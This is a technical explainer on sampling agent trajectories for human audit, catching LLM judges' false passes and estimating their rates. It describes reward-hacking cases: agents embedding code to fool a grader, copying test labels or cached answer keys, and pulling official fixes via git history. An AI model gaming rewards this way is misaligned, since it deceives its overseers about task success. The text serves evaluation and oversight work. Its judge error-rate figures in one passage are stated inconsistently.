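# Choosing which agent trajectories human auditors review

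## What a human audit of agent trajectories is for

In a human audit of agent trajectories, people read some of the records that AI agents leave and decide whether their automatic scores are right. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with an environment, such as a code repository, a web browser or an airline's booking system. The model receives the instructions and everything that has happened so far, chooses an action (run a command, look up a customer, send a message), receives the result and chooses again, until the task ends.

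A trajectory is the full record of one agent run, including the instructions, reasoning, actions, tool outputs and final result. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), which proposes a database for these records, defines a trajectory as the sequence of requests, messages and tool executions that an agent produces while completing a task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, prefers "transcript" and treats "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms. Trajectories are long and numerous, and Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) point out in *Signals* that reviewing every one is slow and too expensive, whether people or language models do it. People therefore read only a few, and someone has to choose them.

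### How a judge's mistake becomes a false pass

A run has usually been scored automatically before any person looks at it. For some tasks, an ordinary program can run tests on the agent's code, or compare the final state of a customer database with the state a correct agent would have left. Other tasks can't be checked this way, because no fixed rule settles, for example, whether an email to a landlord covers what the user wanted. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of training methods for agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes the usual approach to such tasks, which is to have a language model score them. This model, called the judge, receives all or part of the trajectory with instructions on what counts as success, and returns a verdict.

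The score from the judge or the test is the reward. Developers use it to rank agents and, in reinforcement learning, to adjust the model so that behaviour earning a high reward becomes more likely.

A judge that returns pass or fail can fail good work or pass bad work. The second error is a false pass, where a trajectory earns reward although a careful human reviewer would not accept it. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that false passes, more than overall agreement with the truth, determine whether a judge is safe to deploy. They matter in training because each one pushes the agent towards doing the same thing again.

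*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which agents run errands on a simulated smartphone, and in its search tasks the grader checks only the agent's final message to the user. In one run, the agent had to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. In its written reasoning, it sensibly planned to count the events for each contact and take the largest count. But the message it sent promised to report the result and then turned into template code with nested if-statements, which gave the user no meaningful information. The language model that compared the message with the reference answer passed it.

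Froger and colleagues used this grader as the reward in a reinforcement learning experiment, and during training the agent learned to embed increasingly complex code in its messages. They stopped this behavior by adding another check on message style that did not depend on the task.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting flaws in the reward function to get high scores without fulfilling the underlying objective. In one of its examples, an agent with a machine-learning task sets the predicted labels equal to the true labels of the test set. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes agents in his own production systems that found cached answer keys in their environment and reached a 100% pass rate, when their true capability was 68%.

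Many false passes come from a judge that is too lenient rather than from an exploit. Froger and colleagues labelled 450 trajectories by hand and had a language model judge the same runs, giving it all the success criteria. Only 53% of the trajectories it passed deserved to pass. The figure was 99% for their own verifier, which uses exact checks wherever it can and calls a language model only for things like the wording of a message.

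Whether a run passes sometimes depends on what the reviewer means by acceptable. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) shows a question-answering run that ends with the right name, but the agent wasted eight search cycles along the way. At the last verification step, it reasoned that the man was a software engineer and then answered "yes" when asked whether he was an actor. The run is a success if only the final answer is labeled, but a reviewer who cares about the steps would probably reject it. Whoever runs an audit has to settle which standard applies before the first review, or the number of false passes means nothing.

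### Three uses of a human label

A human label is a reviewer's verdict on a trajectory, perhaps with a note on what went wrong. People collect these labels for estimation, discovery and correction, and in practice they tend to mix the three purposes.

Estimation means measuring how often the judge is wrong. *ParaAgent* (2026), a paper on training agents to act in parallel, includes a typical small check. It used a language-model judge to supply part of the reward, and compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 100 trajectories. The two agreed on 89% of trajectories for quality, 83% for faithfulness and 81% for utility. If the 100 were drawn at random, the standard error of these figures (the typical distance between a sample estimate and the true value in the whole pool) would be 3 to 4 percentage points. The check shows that the judge is roughly accurate, but not whether it more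 often passes bad runs or fails good ones, because an agreement rate counts both errors together.

The direction matters because the two errors distort a pass rate differently. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a judge that passes 30% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones. If half of an agent's answers are truly good, this judge reports

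0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

Suppose a judge model passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones. It reports a success rate of 0.60 for an agent whose true rate is 0.50, and 0.84 for an agent whose true rate is 0.90. It overrates the weak agent and underrates the strong one, so a real difference of 40 points appears as 24. With human labels on a calibration sample, one can measure the judge's two error rates and correct for them. The true rate equals (reported rate + share of bad answers failed − 1) / (share of good answers passed + share of bad answers failed − 1). For the weak agent, this gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50. Lee and colleagues write about single answers, but the arithmetic is the same for trajectories.

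Discovery means finding kinds of failure that nobody has described yet. A judge is weak at this because its instructions list failures that somebody has already thought of. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, tested this on a known exploit in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, where some agents ran "git log" and copied the official fix from the project's history. Claude Opus 4.6, a strong language model, rated one such action "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after they gave it the report that described the exploit. They then used a tool that picks out unusual clusters of actions for a person to inspect, and found the same hole, previously unknown, in another coding benchmark, Commit0. After the maintainers closed it, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

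Correction means using the labels to improve the judge, either by rewriting its instructions until its verdicts match the labels or by training the model on them directly. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics* takes the first approach, keeping the judge model frozen while an optimiser rewrites the text of its rubric against a small set of labelled trajectories. Those labels came from the recorded outcomes of the tasks, but human verdicts can fill the same role. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on the individual criticisms that judges made of agents, and they list training better judges among the intended uses. Discovery can also help with correction. When Zhong and colleagues added descriptions of the behaviours they had found to the instructions of weaker judges, detection improved by up to 6.5 points of AUC, a measure of how reliably a judge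 ranks bad behaviour above good.

### Why one sample rarely serves all three

Each purpose calls for a different set of trajectories. For estimation, every trajectory needs a known chance of selection, and reviewers will mostly read uneventful runs because most runs are uneventful. For discovery, one clear example of a new failure is nearly as useful as twenty, so reviewers should read whatever looks strange, and the selection method hardly matters. For correction, reviewers need many trajectories that the judge gets wrong or nearly wrong. *Metric Match* (2026), on choosing texts for human annotation, finds this split in existing practice: researchers who correct for a judge's bias usually label a random subset, while those who want the most information per label pick the items with the highest uncertainty or diversity.

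A study by Chen and colleagues shows how large the conflict can be. They drew three samples of 100 trajectories each from the public records of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Three annotators, who did not know which sample a trajectory came from, marked whether it would help a developer improve the agent. They judged 54% of the random sample useful, compared with 74% of a sample of conversations with at least ten user messages and 82% of a sample chosen by easily detected warning signs, such as repeated tool calls or a user rephrasing a request. Random sampling therefore looks like the worst choice for a developer with limited hours, but the other two samples probably overstate how often the agent fails. The benchmark's own scoring had marked 37 of the random trajectories as failures, against 70 of the long conversations and 52 of those with warning signs. Anyone who estimated the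 pool's failure rate from the long conversations would have put it at nearly twice its likely value.

A sample can also make a question impossible to answer. To save reading time, Pisupati and colleagues sent annotators only trajectories in which a judge had flagged at least one error. Their data can show how often a flag was justified but not how many errors the judges missed, and the purpose of an audit for false passes is to find runs in which a judge missed an error.

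Human labels also become unreliable for estimating a judge's accuracy once they have been used to correct the judge. To build a benchmark of code quality, Wahi tuned a strong model until it came within 0.3, on average, of the scores senior engineers had given to 15 directories of code, then let the model label the other 39. The 0.3 gap is weak evidence of how close the model comes to human judgement on those 39, because the tuning went on until the gap on the first 15 was small. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics* avoids the problem by testing the finished rubric on trajectories from tasks not used in the tuning.

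A shared sample is still possible. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of shopping agents, drew 200 episodes uniformly at random, and one researcher read a subset without a list of failures to look for, noting wherever the agent departed from the user's request. This works when failures are common enough to appear in a random sample. The rarer they are, the more time auditors spend reading good runs.

### The budget and the worked pool

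The labelling budget is the number of reviews, or hours of review, available for an audit. If the budget is 200 reviews and each takes 30 minutes, the audit takes 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. Reviewing a pool of 10,000 trajectories at the same speed would take 5,000 hours.

Both the time per review and the number of trajectories covered can change. The 30 minutes per review matches what Pisupati and colleagues measured for coding runs when reviewers only had to check flagged errors. At the two hours they cite for SWE-bench trajectories, 200 reviews would take 400 hours. Since a review is one person reading one trajectory, 200 reviews would cover only 66 trajectories with three readers each. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, used three annotators per trajectory and two senior reviewers to settle disagreements. The whole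 effort took roughly 800 hours.

Ways of allocating the 200 reviews are easier to compare on a pool whose false passes are already known. The invented pool below has 10,000 trajectories, of which 300 (3%) are false passes. The table divides the pool in two ways, by the pattern of the judges' scores and by type of task.

| Part of the invented pool | Trajectories | False passes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
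| **By region** | | | |
| Top 1,000 by reward | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| Two judges disagree (outside the top 1,000) | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Everything else | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| **By task type** | | | |
| Coding | 5,000 | 200 | 4% |
| Customer service | 4,000 | 40 | 1% |
| Research | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| **Whole pool** | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

The 300 false passes are the same ones in both halves of the table. In a real audit nobody knows the values in the last two columns, and auditors review trajectories to learn something about them. The invented numbers favour reviewing trajectories with high rewards or disagreement between the judges, since those 2,000 trajectories contain 220 of the 300 false passes. The remaining 80 are among the 8,000 trajectories where the reward is unremarkable and the two judges agree.

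Four selection rules could decide where the 200 reviews go:

- Random sampling gives every trajectory in the pool the same chance of review.
- Stratifying by task type divides the pool into groups, called strata, and draws a set number of trajectories at random from each.
- Oversampling high-reward trajectories gives the runs with the highest scores a larger chance of review than the rest.
- Sampling where judges disagree scores every trajectory with two judges and concentrates the reviews on those where the verdicts differ.

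## Random sampling, and how to weight an uneven sample

Of the four selection rules, simple random sampling has the fewest ways to go wrong, and an auditor needs four steps to carry it out:

1. Fix the pool. The auditor lists the trajectory identifiers and closes the list, so that nobody can add or drop runs after the draw. The list also settles the denominator. Only a rewarded run can be a false pass, so if the judge had passed 6,000 of the 10,000 trajectories in the worked pool, the 300 false passes would be 3% of all runs but 5% of the passes.
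2. Draw with a recorded seed. A random number generator started from the same seed always returns the same numbers, so anyone who has the seed can reproduce the 200 identifiers and check that nobody redrew the sample until it looked right.
3. Review everything on the list, in the order drawn. If the money runs out after 120 reviews, those 120 are still a random sample. Skipping hard cases does more damage. Suppose reviewers find 6 false passes but give up on 10 very long trajectories. The rate in the sample could then be anything from 3%, if all ten were fine, to 8%, if none were.
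4. Report the number of false passes, the number of reviews and an interval around the rate.

The random draw is what entitles the auditor to generalise. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out how little the labels establish without it. If 6 of 200 reviewed trajectories are false passes and nothing connects the other 9,800 to them, the pool could hold as few as 6 false passes or as many as 9,806. With a random draw, the sample rate equals the pool rate on average, and its standard error in the worked pool is

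√(0.03 × 0.97 / 200 × 0.98) ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2 percentage points. The factor 0.98 is the unread share of the pool. It is so close to 1 that the size of the pool hardly matters: 200 reviews from a pool of a million would have a standard error of 1.21 points instead of 1.19. The number of reviews matters a great deal. Halving the standard error takes about 800 reviews, or 400 hours at 30 minutes each.

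An audit of 200 trajectories from the example pool finds 6 false passes on average, and more than 95% of such samples contain between 2 and 11. The usual interval, the rate plus or minus two standard errors, is unreliable for counts this small. For 6 in 200 it gives 0.6% to 5.4%, and for 0 in 200 it has zero width, which wrongly implies that the pool is certain to contain no false passes.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated directly from the count of false passes. For 6 false passes in 200 reviews, its upper end is the true rate at which 6 or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which 6 or more would. This interval runs from 1.1% to 6.4%, or between 110 and 640 false passes in the worked pool. For k false passes in n reviews, statistical software computes the ends as the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1,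 n − k). The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time and often more, so it is a little wider than necessary.

### Rare failures, and samples that contain none

Random sampling does much worse on rare failures. If a share p of the pool has some failure, the probability that n random reviews all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to several rates.

| True failure rate | Expected number in 200 reviews | Chance of seeing at least one | Reviews for a 95% chance of seeing one |
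|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6 | 99.8% | about 100 |
| 2% | 4 | 98% | about 150 |
| 1% | 2 | 87% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 2% | about 30,000 |

A failure that affects 1 trajectory in 1,000 therefore has an 18% chance of appearing in the 200 reviews. Making it almost certain to appear would take 3,000 reviews, or 1,500 hours. If the pool has only 10,000 trajectories, about 2,600 reviews are enough, because they cover about a quarter of it. Estimating the failure's rate takes more reviews than finding one case. To estimate it with a standard error of about a third of its value, reviewers need to find around ten cases, which takes about 10,000 reviews.

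The last column of the table is close to 3 divided by the failure rate. The same approximation gives the rule of three: if n random reviews find no failures, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05, where p is the failure rate, which gives n × p ≈ 3.0 when p is small. At that confidence level, a sample of 200 with no failures rules out rates above 1.5%, so a pool of 10,000 could still contain 150 false passes. Software that computes a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval will give an upper limit of 1.8% for the same sample, because it reserves half of the 5% error for the lower end even though the lower end is zero.

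Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show that a sample with no failures does not establish a failure rate of zero. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and a version of it trained to compare secret tokens safely. The failure was using a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs of either version typically contained no failures, which by the rule of three puts both rates below 0.15% but leaves open whether the training helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to show that it did make the failure rarer. This was feasible because a parser labelled the runs, whereas human reviewers would need 50,000 hours to label every 100,000 runs.

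Their more efficient method changes the model's token probabilities until the failure is common, measures the failure rate, and extrapolates back to the original model. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, it estimated failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates fell within a factor of three of direct measurements. But it has to generate new runs from two versions of the model, so an auditor who has only a finished pool of trajectories can't use it.

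Developers seldom publish base rates for real agent pools, but Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, gives one. The share of trajectories with confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% during reinforcement learning. Each training step used about 25,000 trajectories, so 2% of a step would be about 500. The share was measured by a language-model agent that compares several attempts at the same coding task and sets a run's reward to zero when it finds evidence that the run relied on a leaked or external answer.

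The figure probably underestimates the false-pass rate, because it leaves out hacks that the grader missed and false passes with other causes, such as tests that checked too little. Before training, Xiaomi had also spent several rounds closing the exploits that a dedicated "hack agent" could find. Auditors would find about four cases in 200 random reviews if the true rate were 2%, and probably none if it were 0.1%.

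### Weighting by the chance of selection

Auditors who want to see more failures will read suspicious trajectories more often than others. They can still get an unbiased estimate of the failure rate for the whole pool, as long as they know every trajectory's selection probability and none is zero.

In an invented pool of 1,000 coding runs, the agent edited a test file in 100. Those edits look suspicious, so the auditor reviews each of these runs with probability 1/2 and each of the other 900 with probability 1/9. That gives about 50 reviews from the suspicious group and 100 from the rest. The pool contains 38 false passes, 20 in the suspicious group and 18 in the rest, so the true rate is 3.8%. A typical audit finds 10 of the 20 and 2 of the 18. Dividing those 12 false passes by the 150 reviews gives 8%, more than twice the true rate.

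Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each finding by the chance that the auditor would have seen it:

estimated rate = (1 / pool size) × sum over reviewed trajectories of (verdict / selection probability),

where the verdict is 1 for a false pass and 0 otherwise. Each false pass from the suspicious group counts as 2 and each one from the rest counts as 9, so the estimate is (10 × 2 + 2 × 9) / 1,000 = 3.8%.

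The example came out exactly right because it used average numbers of findings, but the method is right on average for any pool. A false pass with a selection probability of 1/9 adds 9 to the sum in one draw out of nine and nothing in the other eight, so on average it adds 1, as it would if reviewers read the whole pool. The same holds for every false pass, whatever its selection probability, and an acceptable run always adds 0. The average of the sum is therefore the true number of false passes.

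The estimate would still be unbiased if the auditor's suspicion were wrong and edited test files turned out to be harmless, but it would be less precise. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate also stays unbiased when the auditor changes the probabilities as labels come in. A trajectory's probability of being sampled may depend on its judge scores and on every earlier verdict, but not on its own verdict.

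The method doesn't work if a reviewer picks whatever looks interesting, because there is then no probability to divide by. So a random number generator has to make each choice, and the auditor has to log the probability it used. If the generator decides separately for each trajectory, the number of reviews will also vary, here by about 11 either side of 150.

In this example the weighted estimate has a standard error of 1.28 percentage points, against 1.47 if the auditor had given all 1,000 runs the same 15% chance. The gain is modest even though the hunch was quite good. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the 18 false passes among the ordinary runs. The audit usually finds one, two or three of them, and each one it finds moves the estimate by nearly a percentage point.

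### Adding a prediction for every unread trajectory

Inverse-probability weighting makes no use of the unread trajectories, although the auditor has judge scores for all of them. Augmented inverse-probability weighting uses those scores. It starts from a model's prediction for every trajectory in the pool and then uses the reviewed ones to correct the predictions:

estimated rate = (1 / pool size) × [sum of all predictions + sum over reviewed trajectories of (verdict − prediction) / selection probability].

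Suppose the model gives each of the 100 suspicious runs a 0.30 chance of being a false pass and each of the other 900 a 0.01 chance. Both numbers are wrong. The predictions add up to 30 + 9 = 39 false passes. Reviewers read 50 of the suspicious runs and found 10 false passes where the model predicted 15. Each of these runs stands for two, so the shortfall of 5 takes 10 off the total. Reviewers also read 100 of the ordinary runs and found 2 false passes where the model predicted 1. Each of these runs stands for nine, so the excess of 1 adds 9. The estimate is 39 − 10 + 9 = 38 false passes, or 3.8%, as before.

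Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, prove that the estimate stays unbiased however bad the predictions are, as long as the prediction for a trajectory never uses that trajectory's own human label. A model fitted to that label could reproduce it, so the difference between verdict and prediction would be zero and the errors on unread trajectories would go uncorrected. Ameur and colleagues prevent this by splitting the trajectories into groups and predicting the labels in each group with a model fitted on the others. Gao and colleagues, who handle a stream of incoming items, fit a random forest only to labels that arrived earlier.

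The estimate stays right on average even when the predictions are bad, but only good predictions make it more precise. In the example, the standard error falls from 1.28 to 1.26 points, which is hardly worth the effort, because the model predicts 0.01 for all 900 ordinary runs and so doesn't help find the 18 false passes among them. If it instead predicted 0.5 for 28 of those runs, 14 of them false passes, and 0 for the rest, the standard error would be about 1.0 points. The method is therefore likely to help little when no available model can distinguish false passes from good runs.

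### Why the probabilities need a floor

Both kinds of weighting fail if some trajectories have no chance of review. In the example pool, an auditor who never samples the 8,000 unremarkable trajectories misses their 80 false passes and estimates a false-pass rate of 2.2% instead of 3%. Reviewing more of the other trajectories won't correct the estimate.

A tiny probability is nearly as bad. If each of those 8,000 trajectories has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, reviewers read about eight of them, and 92% of audits find none of the 80 false passes. In the other 8%, each false pass found counts as 1,000 and adds ten percentage points to the estimate. The estimates would still average out to the correct rate over many audits, but nobody runs that many. The standard error from this region alone is 2.8 points, nearly as large as the rate being estimated.

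The remedy is to give every trajectory a minimum selection probability, even if it looks unremarkable. With a floor of 1 in 100, no finding counts for more than 100 trajectories, or one percentage point, and the region's contribution to the standard error falls to 0.9 points. The floor uses 80 of the 200 reviews on trajectories that nobody suspects. How to divide the other 120 depends on how uncertain the verdict is in each part of the pool.

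### Human labels spent on correcting the judge

An auditor could instead use the 200 labels to measure the judge's two error rates, then correct the pass rate the judge reports for the whole pool with the formula from Lee and colleagues. This rarely saved labels in tests by Choi and colleagues. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions with known answers, and each model's answers were judged by the other seven, which makes 56 pairs. By their calculation, the correction needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit of the same precision in only 6 of the 56 pairs, and in none on a second benchmark with images.

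The correction divides by the gap between the share of good answers the judge passes and the share of bad answers it passes. When the gap is small, the division magnifies sampling errors in the labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its verdicts would take four times as many human labels as ignoring them. By the same formula, correcting the judge in the earlier example, which passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, would take about 1.6 times as many labels as a random audit when half the answers are good.

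These numbers make the correction look better than it would be in practice, because they are calculated assuming unlimited free verdicts from the judge and a supply of answers already known to be right or wrong. But they are based on single answers, and a judge could do better or worse on agent trajectories.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to keep the correction usable when labels are scarce. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and use the labels to limit the error rates to a plausible range. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the alternatives they compared, and up to about 30% lower when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence. The method assumes the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on unlabelled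 items as on labelled ones, which is reasonable if both come from the same agent.

The assumption can fail when an evaluator measures the judge's error rates once and reuses them for other agents, as a leaderboard might. Suppose the judge above is used on a new agent whose good runs are harder to recognise, and it passes only 70% of them instead of 90%. If half the agent's runs are good and the judge still passes 30% of the bad ones, its overall pass rate is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50, which happens to be right. The correction changes this to (0.50 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.33.

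Ameur and colleagues simulated a benchmark of four agents in which the judge's errors depended on the trajectory, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. Correcting every agent's success rate with the same pair of judge error rates left a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points. The correction used the exact average error rates of the calibration data, so more labels of the same kind would not have helped. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked the four agents correctly. Random human audits with augmented weighting kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points, and their intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time.

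A finer correction did not close the gap. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided trajectories into 48 cells by length, task family and number of tool calls, and estimated the judge's error rates separately in each. The average error was 0.188 with 600 calibration labels and still 0.077 with 4,800. Auditing a random 12% of the agent's own episodes reduced it to about 0.02. They don't report how many episodes that 12% was, so it's unclear which approach needs fewer labels.

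The evidence for the weighted audit is so far a proof and some simulations. The proof covers the bias and also holds for real agents if the human labels are correct and the recorded selection probabilities are accurate. The size of the advantage, 0.245 against 0.003, depends on how much the simulated judge's errors varied between agents. Ameur and colleagues call their data semi-synthetic and say that a test on real agents with live judges is still to come.

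### Looking at the results before the audit ends

Reviews arrive over weeks, and people who check the running total may stop early if the rate seems clear or ask for another fifty reviews if it doesn't. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow for this. It has a 5% chance of missing the true rate at one look planned in advance, and each further look is another chance to miss. Someone who stops as soon as the interval looks decisive is more likely than usual to stop when it misses the true rate.

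Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 episodes and recomputed an ordinary confidence interval after every episode. The interval contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the audits, compared with 99.5% for a confidence sequence.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, constructed so that there is at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. The auditor can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop for any reason.

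One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against each possible failure rate. To test a rate of 10%, the gambler starts with 1 unit, and every clean review multiplies their money by 1.09 while every false pass multiplies it by 0.19. If the rate really is 10%, the game is fair, because 0.9 × 1.09 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 1. Since the money can never go below zero, the chance of ever reaching 20 units in this fair game is at most 1 in 20, however long it lasts. If the gambler does reach 20, which takes thirty-five clean reviews in a row, the auditor can rule out 10%. The full method runs a game like this for every candidate rate, with bets in both directions, and the interval consists of the rates that are not ruled out.

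A single test planned in advance would rule out a 10% rate after 29 clean reviews, so being able to check the result after every review requires six more here. The difference can be much larger. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, an interval computed once from about 500 human labels was 0.07 wide. Their confidence sequence for the same quantity needed about 620 labels to narrow to 0.10, and the four other sequences they compared needed between 734 and 1,121. An auditor who can commit to 200 reviews and wait until they are all done is better off with the ordinary interval.

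The minimum selection probability also affects how quickly the interval narrows. A false pass found in a lightly sampled region can have a weight as large as 1 divided by this probability, so one finding could bankrupt a gambler who bets too much. Bets therefore have to stay below this probability. When it is low, the bets are small and the interval narrows slowly.

The guarantee in Ameur and colleagues' version also requires the true rate to stay the same throughout. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that is still training during the audit or, strictly speaking, drawing without replacement from a fixed pool, because each review slightly changes the rate among the remaining trajectories. The auditor can avoid the second problem by drawing with replacement, so that every draw comes from the whole pool. Only about two of 200 draws from 10,000 trajectories will be repeats, and the auditor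 can reuse the first verdict for those.

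## Stratifying by task type, length and judge score

In a random sample, the number of reviews each task type receives depends on chance. The worked pool has 1,000 research trajectories among its 10,000, so 200 random reviews include 20 of them on average, but 12 or 28 would not be unusual. A type with only 100 trajectories would be missing from about 13% of random 200-review audits. Stratified sampling avoids this by fixing the number of reviews for each group before the draw.

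The auditor first divides the pool into strata, so that each trajectory belongs to exactly one. The division has to use something already on record for every trajectory, such as its task type, its number of steps or its judge score, because the auditor needs to know how large each stratum is. The auditor then sets a quota for each stratum, which is the number of reviews it will receive, and draws that many trajectories at random from inside it. After the reviews, the auditor combines the results by the size of the strata in the pool:

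estimated rate = sum over strata of (stratum's share of the pool × false-pass rate among its reviewed trajectories).

Suppose an auditor reviews 121 coding runs, 49 customer-service runs and 30 research runs from the example pool, and finds 5, 0 and 2 false passes. The estimated false-pass rate is 0.5 × 5/121 + 0.4 × 0/49 + 0.1 × 2/30 = 2.7%. This is equivalent to inverse-probability weighting, with a selection probability of 3% for each research run (30 of 1,000).

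### Proportional, Neyman and cost-adjusted quotas

The standard error of the combined rate is

√(sum over strata of share² × S² / quota),

where share is the stratum's share of the pool and S is the standard deviation of the verdicts inside it. If a fraction p of the stratum are false passes, S = √(p(1 − p)). This is zero when every run in the stratum deserves the same verdict and largest when half of them are false passes. The formula leaves out the correction for the unread share of the pool, which would lower each standard error below by about 0.01 points.

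Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the pool:

quota = budget × share.

Neyman allocation also takes account of how much the verdicts vary:

quota = budget × (share × S) / (sum over strata of share × S).

*TS-Neyman* (2026) traces this rule to a 1934 paper by Neyman and proposes a way to learn S while the labels come in. One more review in a stratum that already has n lowers the squared standard error by about share² × S² / n². If this gain were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a review there would improve the estimate, so the best quotas make the gain equal in every stratum. This happens when n is proportional to share × S. For rare failures, S is close to √p, where p is the false-pass rate, so a stratum with four times the false-pass rate of another should get twice as many reviews per trajectory.

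The table shows what several ways of splitting 200 reviews do to the standard error of the overall false-pass rate in the worked pool.

| Way of splitting 200 reviews | Coding | Customer service | Research | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | about 100 | about 80 | about 20 | 1.21 |
| Proportional quotas | 100 | 80 | 20 | 1.20 |
| Neyman quotas | 121 | 49 | 30 | 1.14 |
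| Equal quotas | 67 | 67 | 66 | 1.32 |

Proportional quotas by task type hardly help because the three types fail at similar rates. The variance of the verdicts across the whole pool is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. Of this, 0.0288 is variation among runs of the same type. Proportional quotas remove only the other 0.0003, which comes from differences between the types and is 1% of the total. They would help much more if the groups had very different failure rates. For example, if an easily computed signal put all 300 false passes into a group of 600 runs, proportional quotas would remove almost half the variance and reduce the standard error to 0.87 points.

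Neyman quotas give a slightly smaller standard error than proportional ones, but they require the false-pass rates that the audit is supposed to find. An auditor who guessed the rates the wrong way round, with 1% for coding and 4% for customer service, would review 66 coding runs, 103 customer-service runs and 31 research runs. The standard error would then be 1.34 points, and this increase over proportional quotas is more than twice the reduction that the correct rates would give.

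Equal quotas do worse than random sampling in the worked pool, and Choi and colleagues found the same with real answers. They stratified GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by the model's reported confidence and estimated its accuracy from 200 labels. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points with equal quotas, 2.46 with proportional quotas and 2.41 with Neyman quotas calculated from the full answer key. The strata were very uneven in size, so equal quotas used many of the labels on strata with few answers.

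Reviews also differ in cost. If the budget is in hours, the quota should be proportional to

share × S / √(cost of one review in that stratum),

by the same argument as before, with the gain from one more review now divided by the time it takes. Suppose a customer-service run takes 15 minutes to review, a coding run 30 and a research run 60. The best use of 100 hours is then 123 coding runs, 70 customer-service runs and 21 research runs, with a standard error of 1.13 points. Neyman quotas that ignore the cost get through only 195 reviews in the same time and reach 1.16. Proportional quotas reach 1.14, because they send fewer reviewers to the slow research runs.

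A similar square root appears in Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, who ask how to divide money between human reviews and calls to a judge. In the simplest case, every item gets a judge verdict and a random share of items also gets a human one. The best share is

√((judge cost / human cost) × E / (V − E)),

where V is the variance of the human verdicts and E is the judge's mean squared error against them. If people accept 70% of runs, V is 0.21. With a judge that is wrong on 10% of runs and costs 1/250 as much as a person, the share is √(0.004 × 0.10 / 0.11), or about 6%.

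The rule makes a judge hard to justify for rare failures. Under the rule, an auditing team should drop the judge and pay only for human reviews once E is nearly as large as V. In the worked pool, V is 0.0291 for whether a run is a false pass, so a second judge added to flag false passes would have to be wrong on fewer than 2.9% of runs, while a judge that never flagged anything would be wrong on 3%.

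### What a quota buys for one task type

The better reason to stratify by task type is to estimate the false-pass rate for each type. Proportional quotas guarantee 20 reviews of research runs, but that is very few, and they contain only 1.2 false passes on average. If reviewers find one, the estimated rate is 5% and the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.1% to 25%, or from 1 to about 250 of the 1,000 research runs. In 29% of audits they will find none, and the interval then reaches up to 17%. One false pass among the 80 customer-service reviews gives an interval from 0.03% to 6.8%. The two intervals overlap so much that the audit couldn't show that research runs have a higher false-pass rate, although in the worked pool their rate is six times as high.

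An auditor who cares about research runs can review more of them with little loss of precision in the overall estimate. With quotas of 80, 60 and 60, the overall standard error rises only from 1.20 to 1.25 points. Reviewers would then expect to find three or four false passes among the 60 research runs, and finding 4 would give a confidence interval of 1.8% to 16%. That interval is wide, but it is enough to show that the problem exists and affects more than a handful of runs. It therefore helps to decide before drawing the sample which task types need their own estimate.

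### Trajectory length

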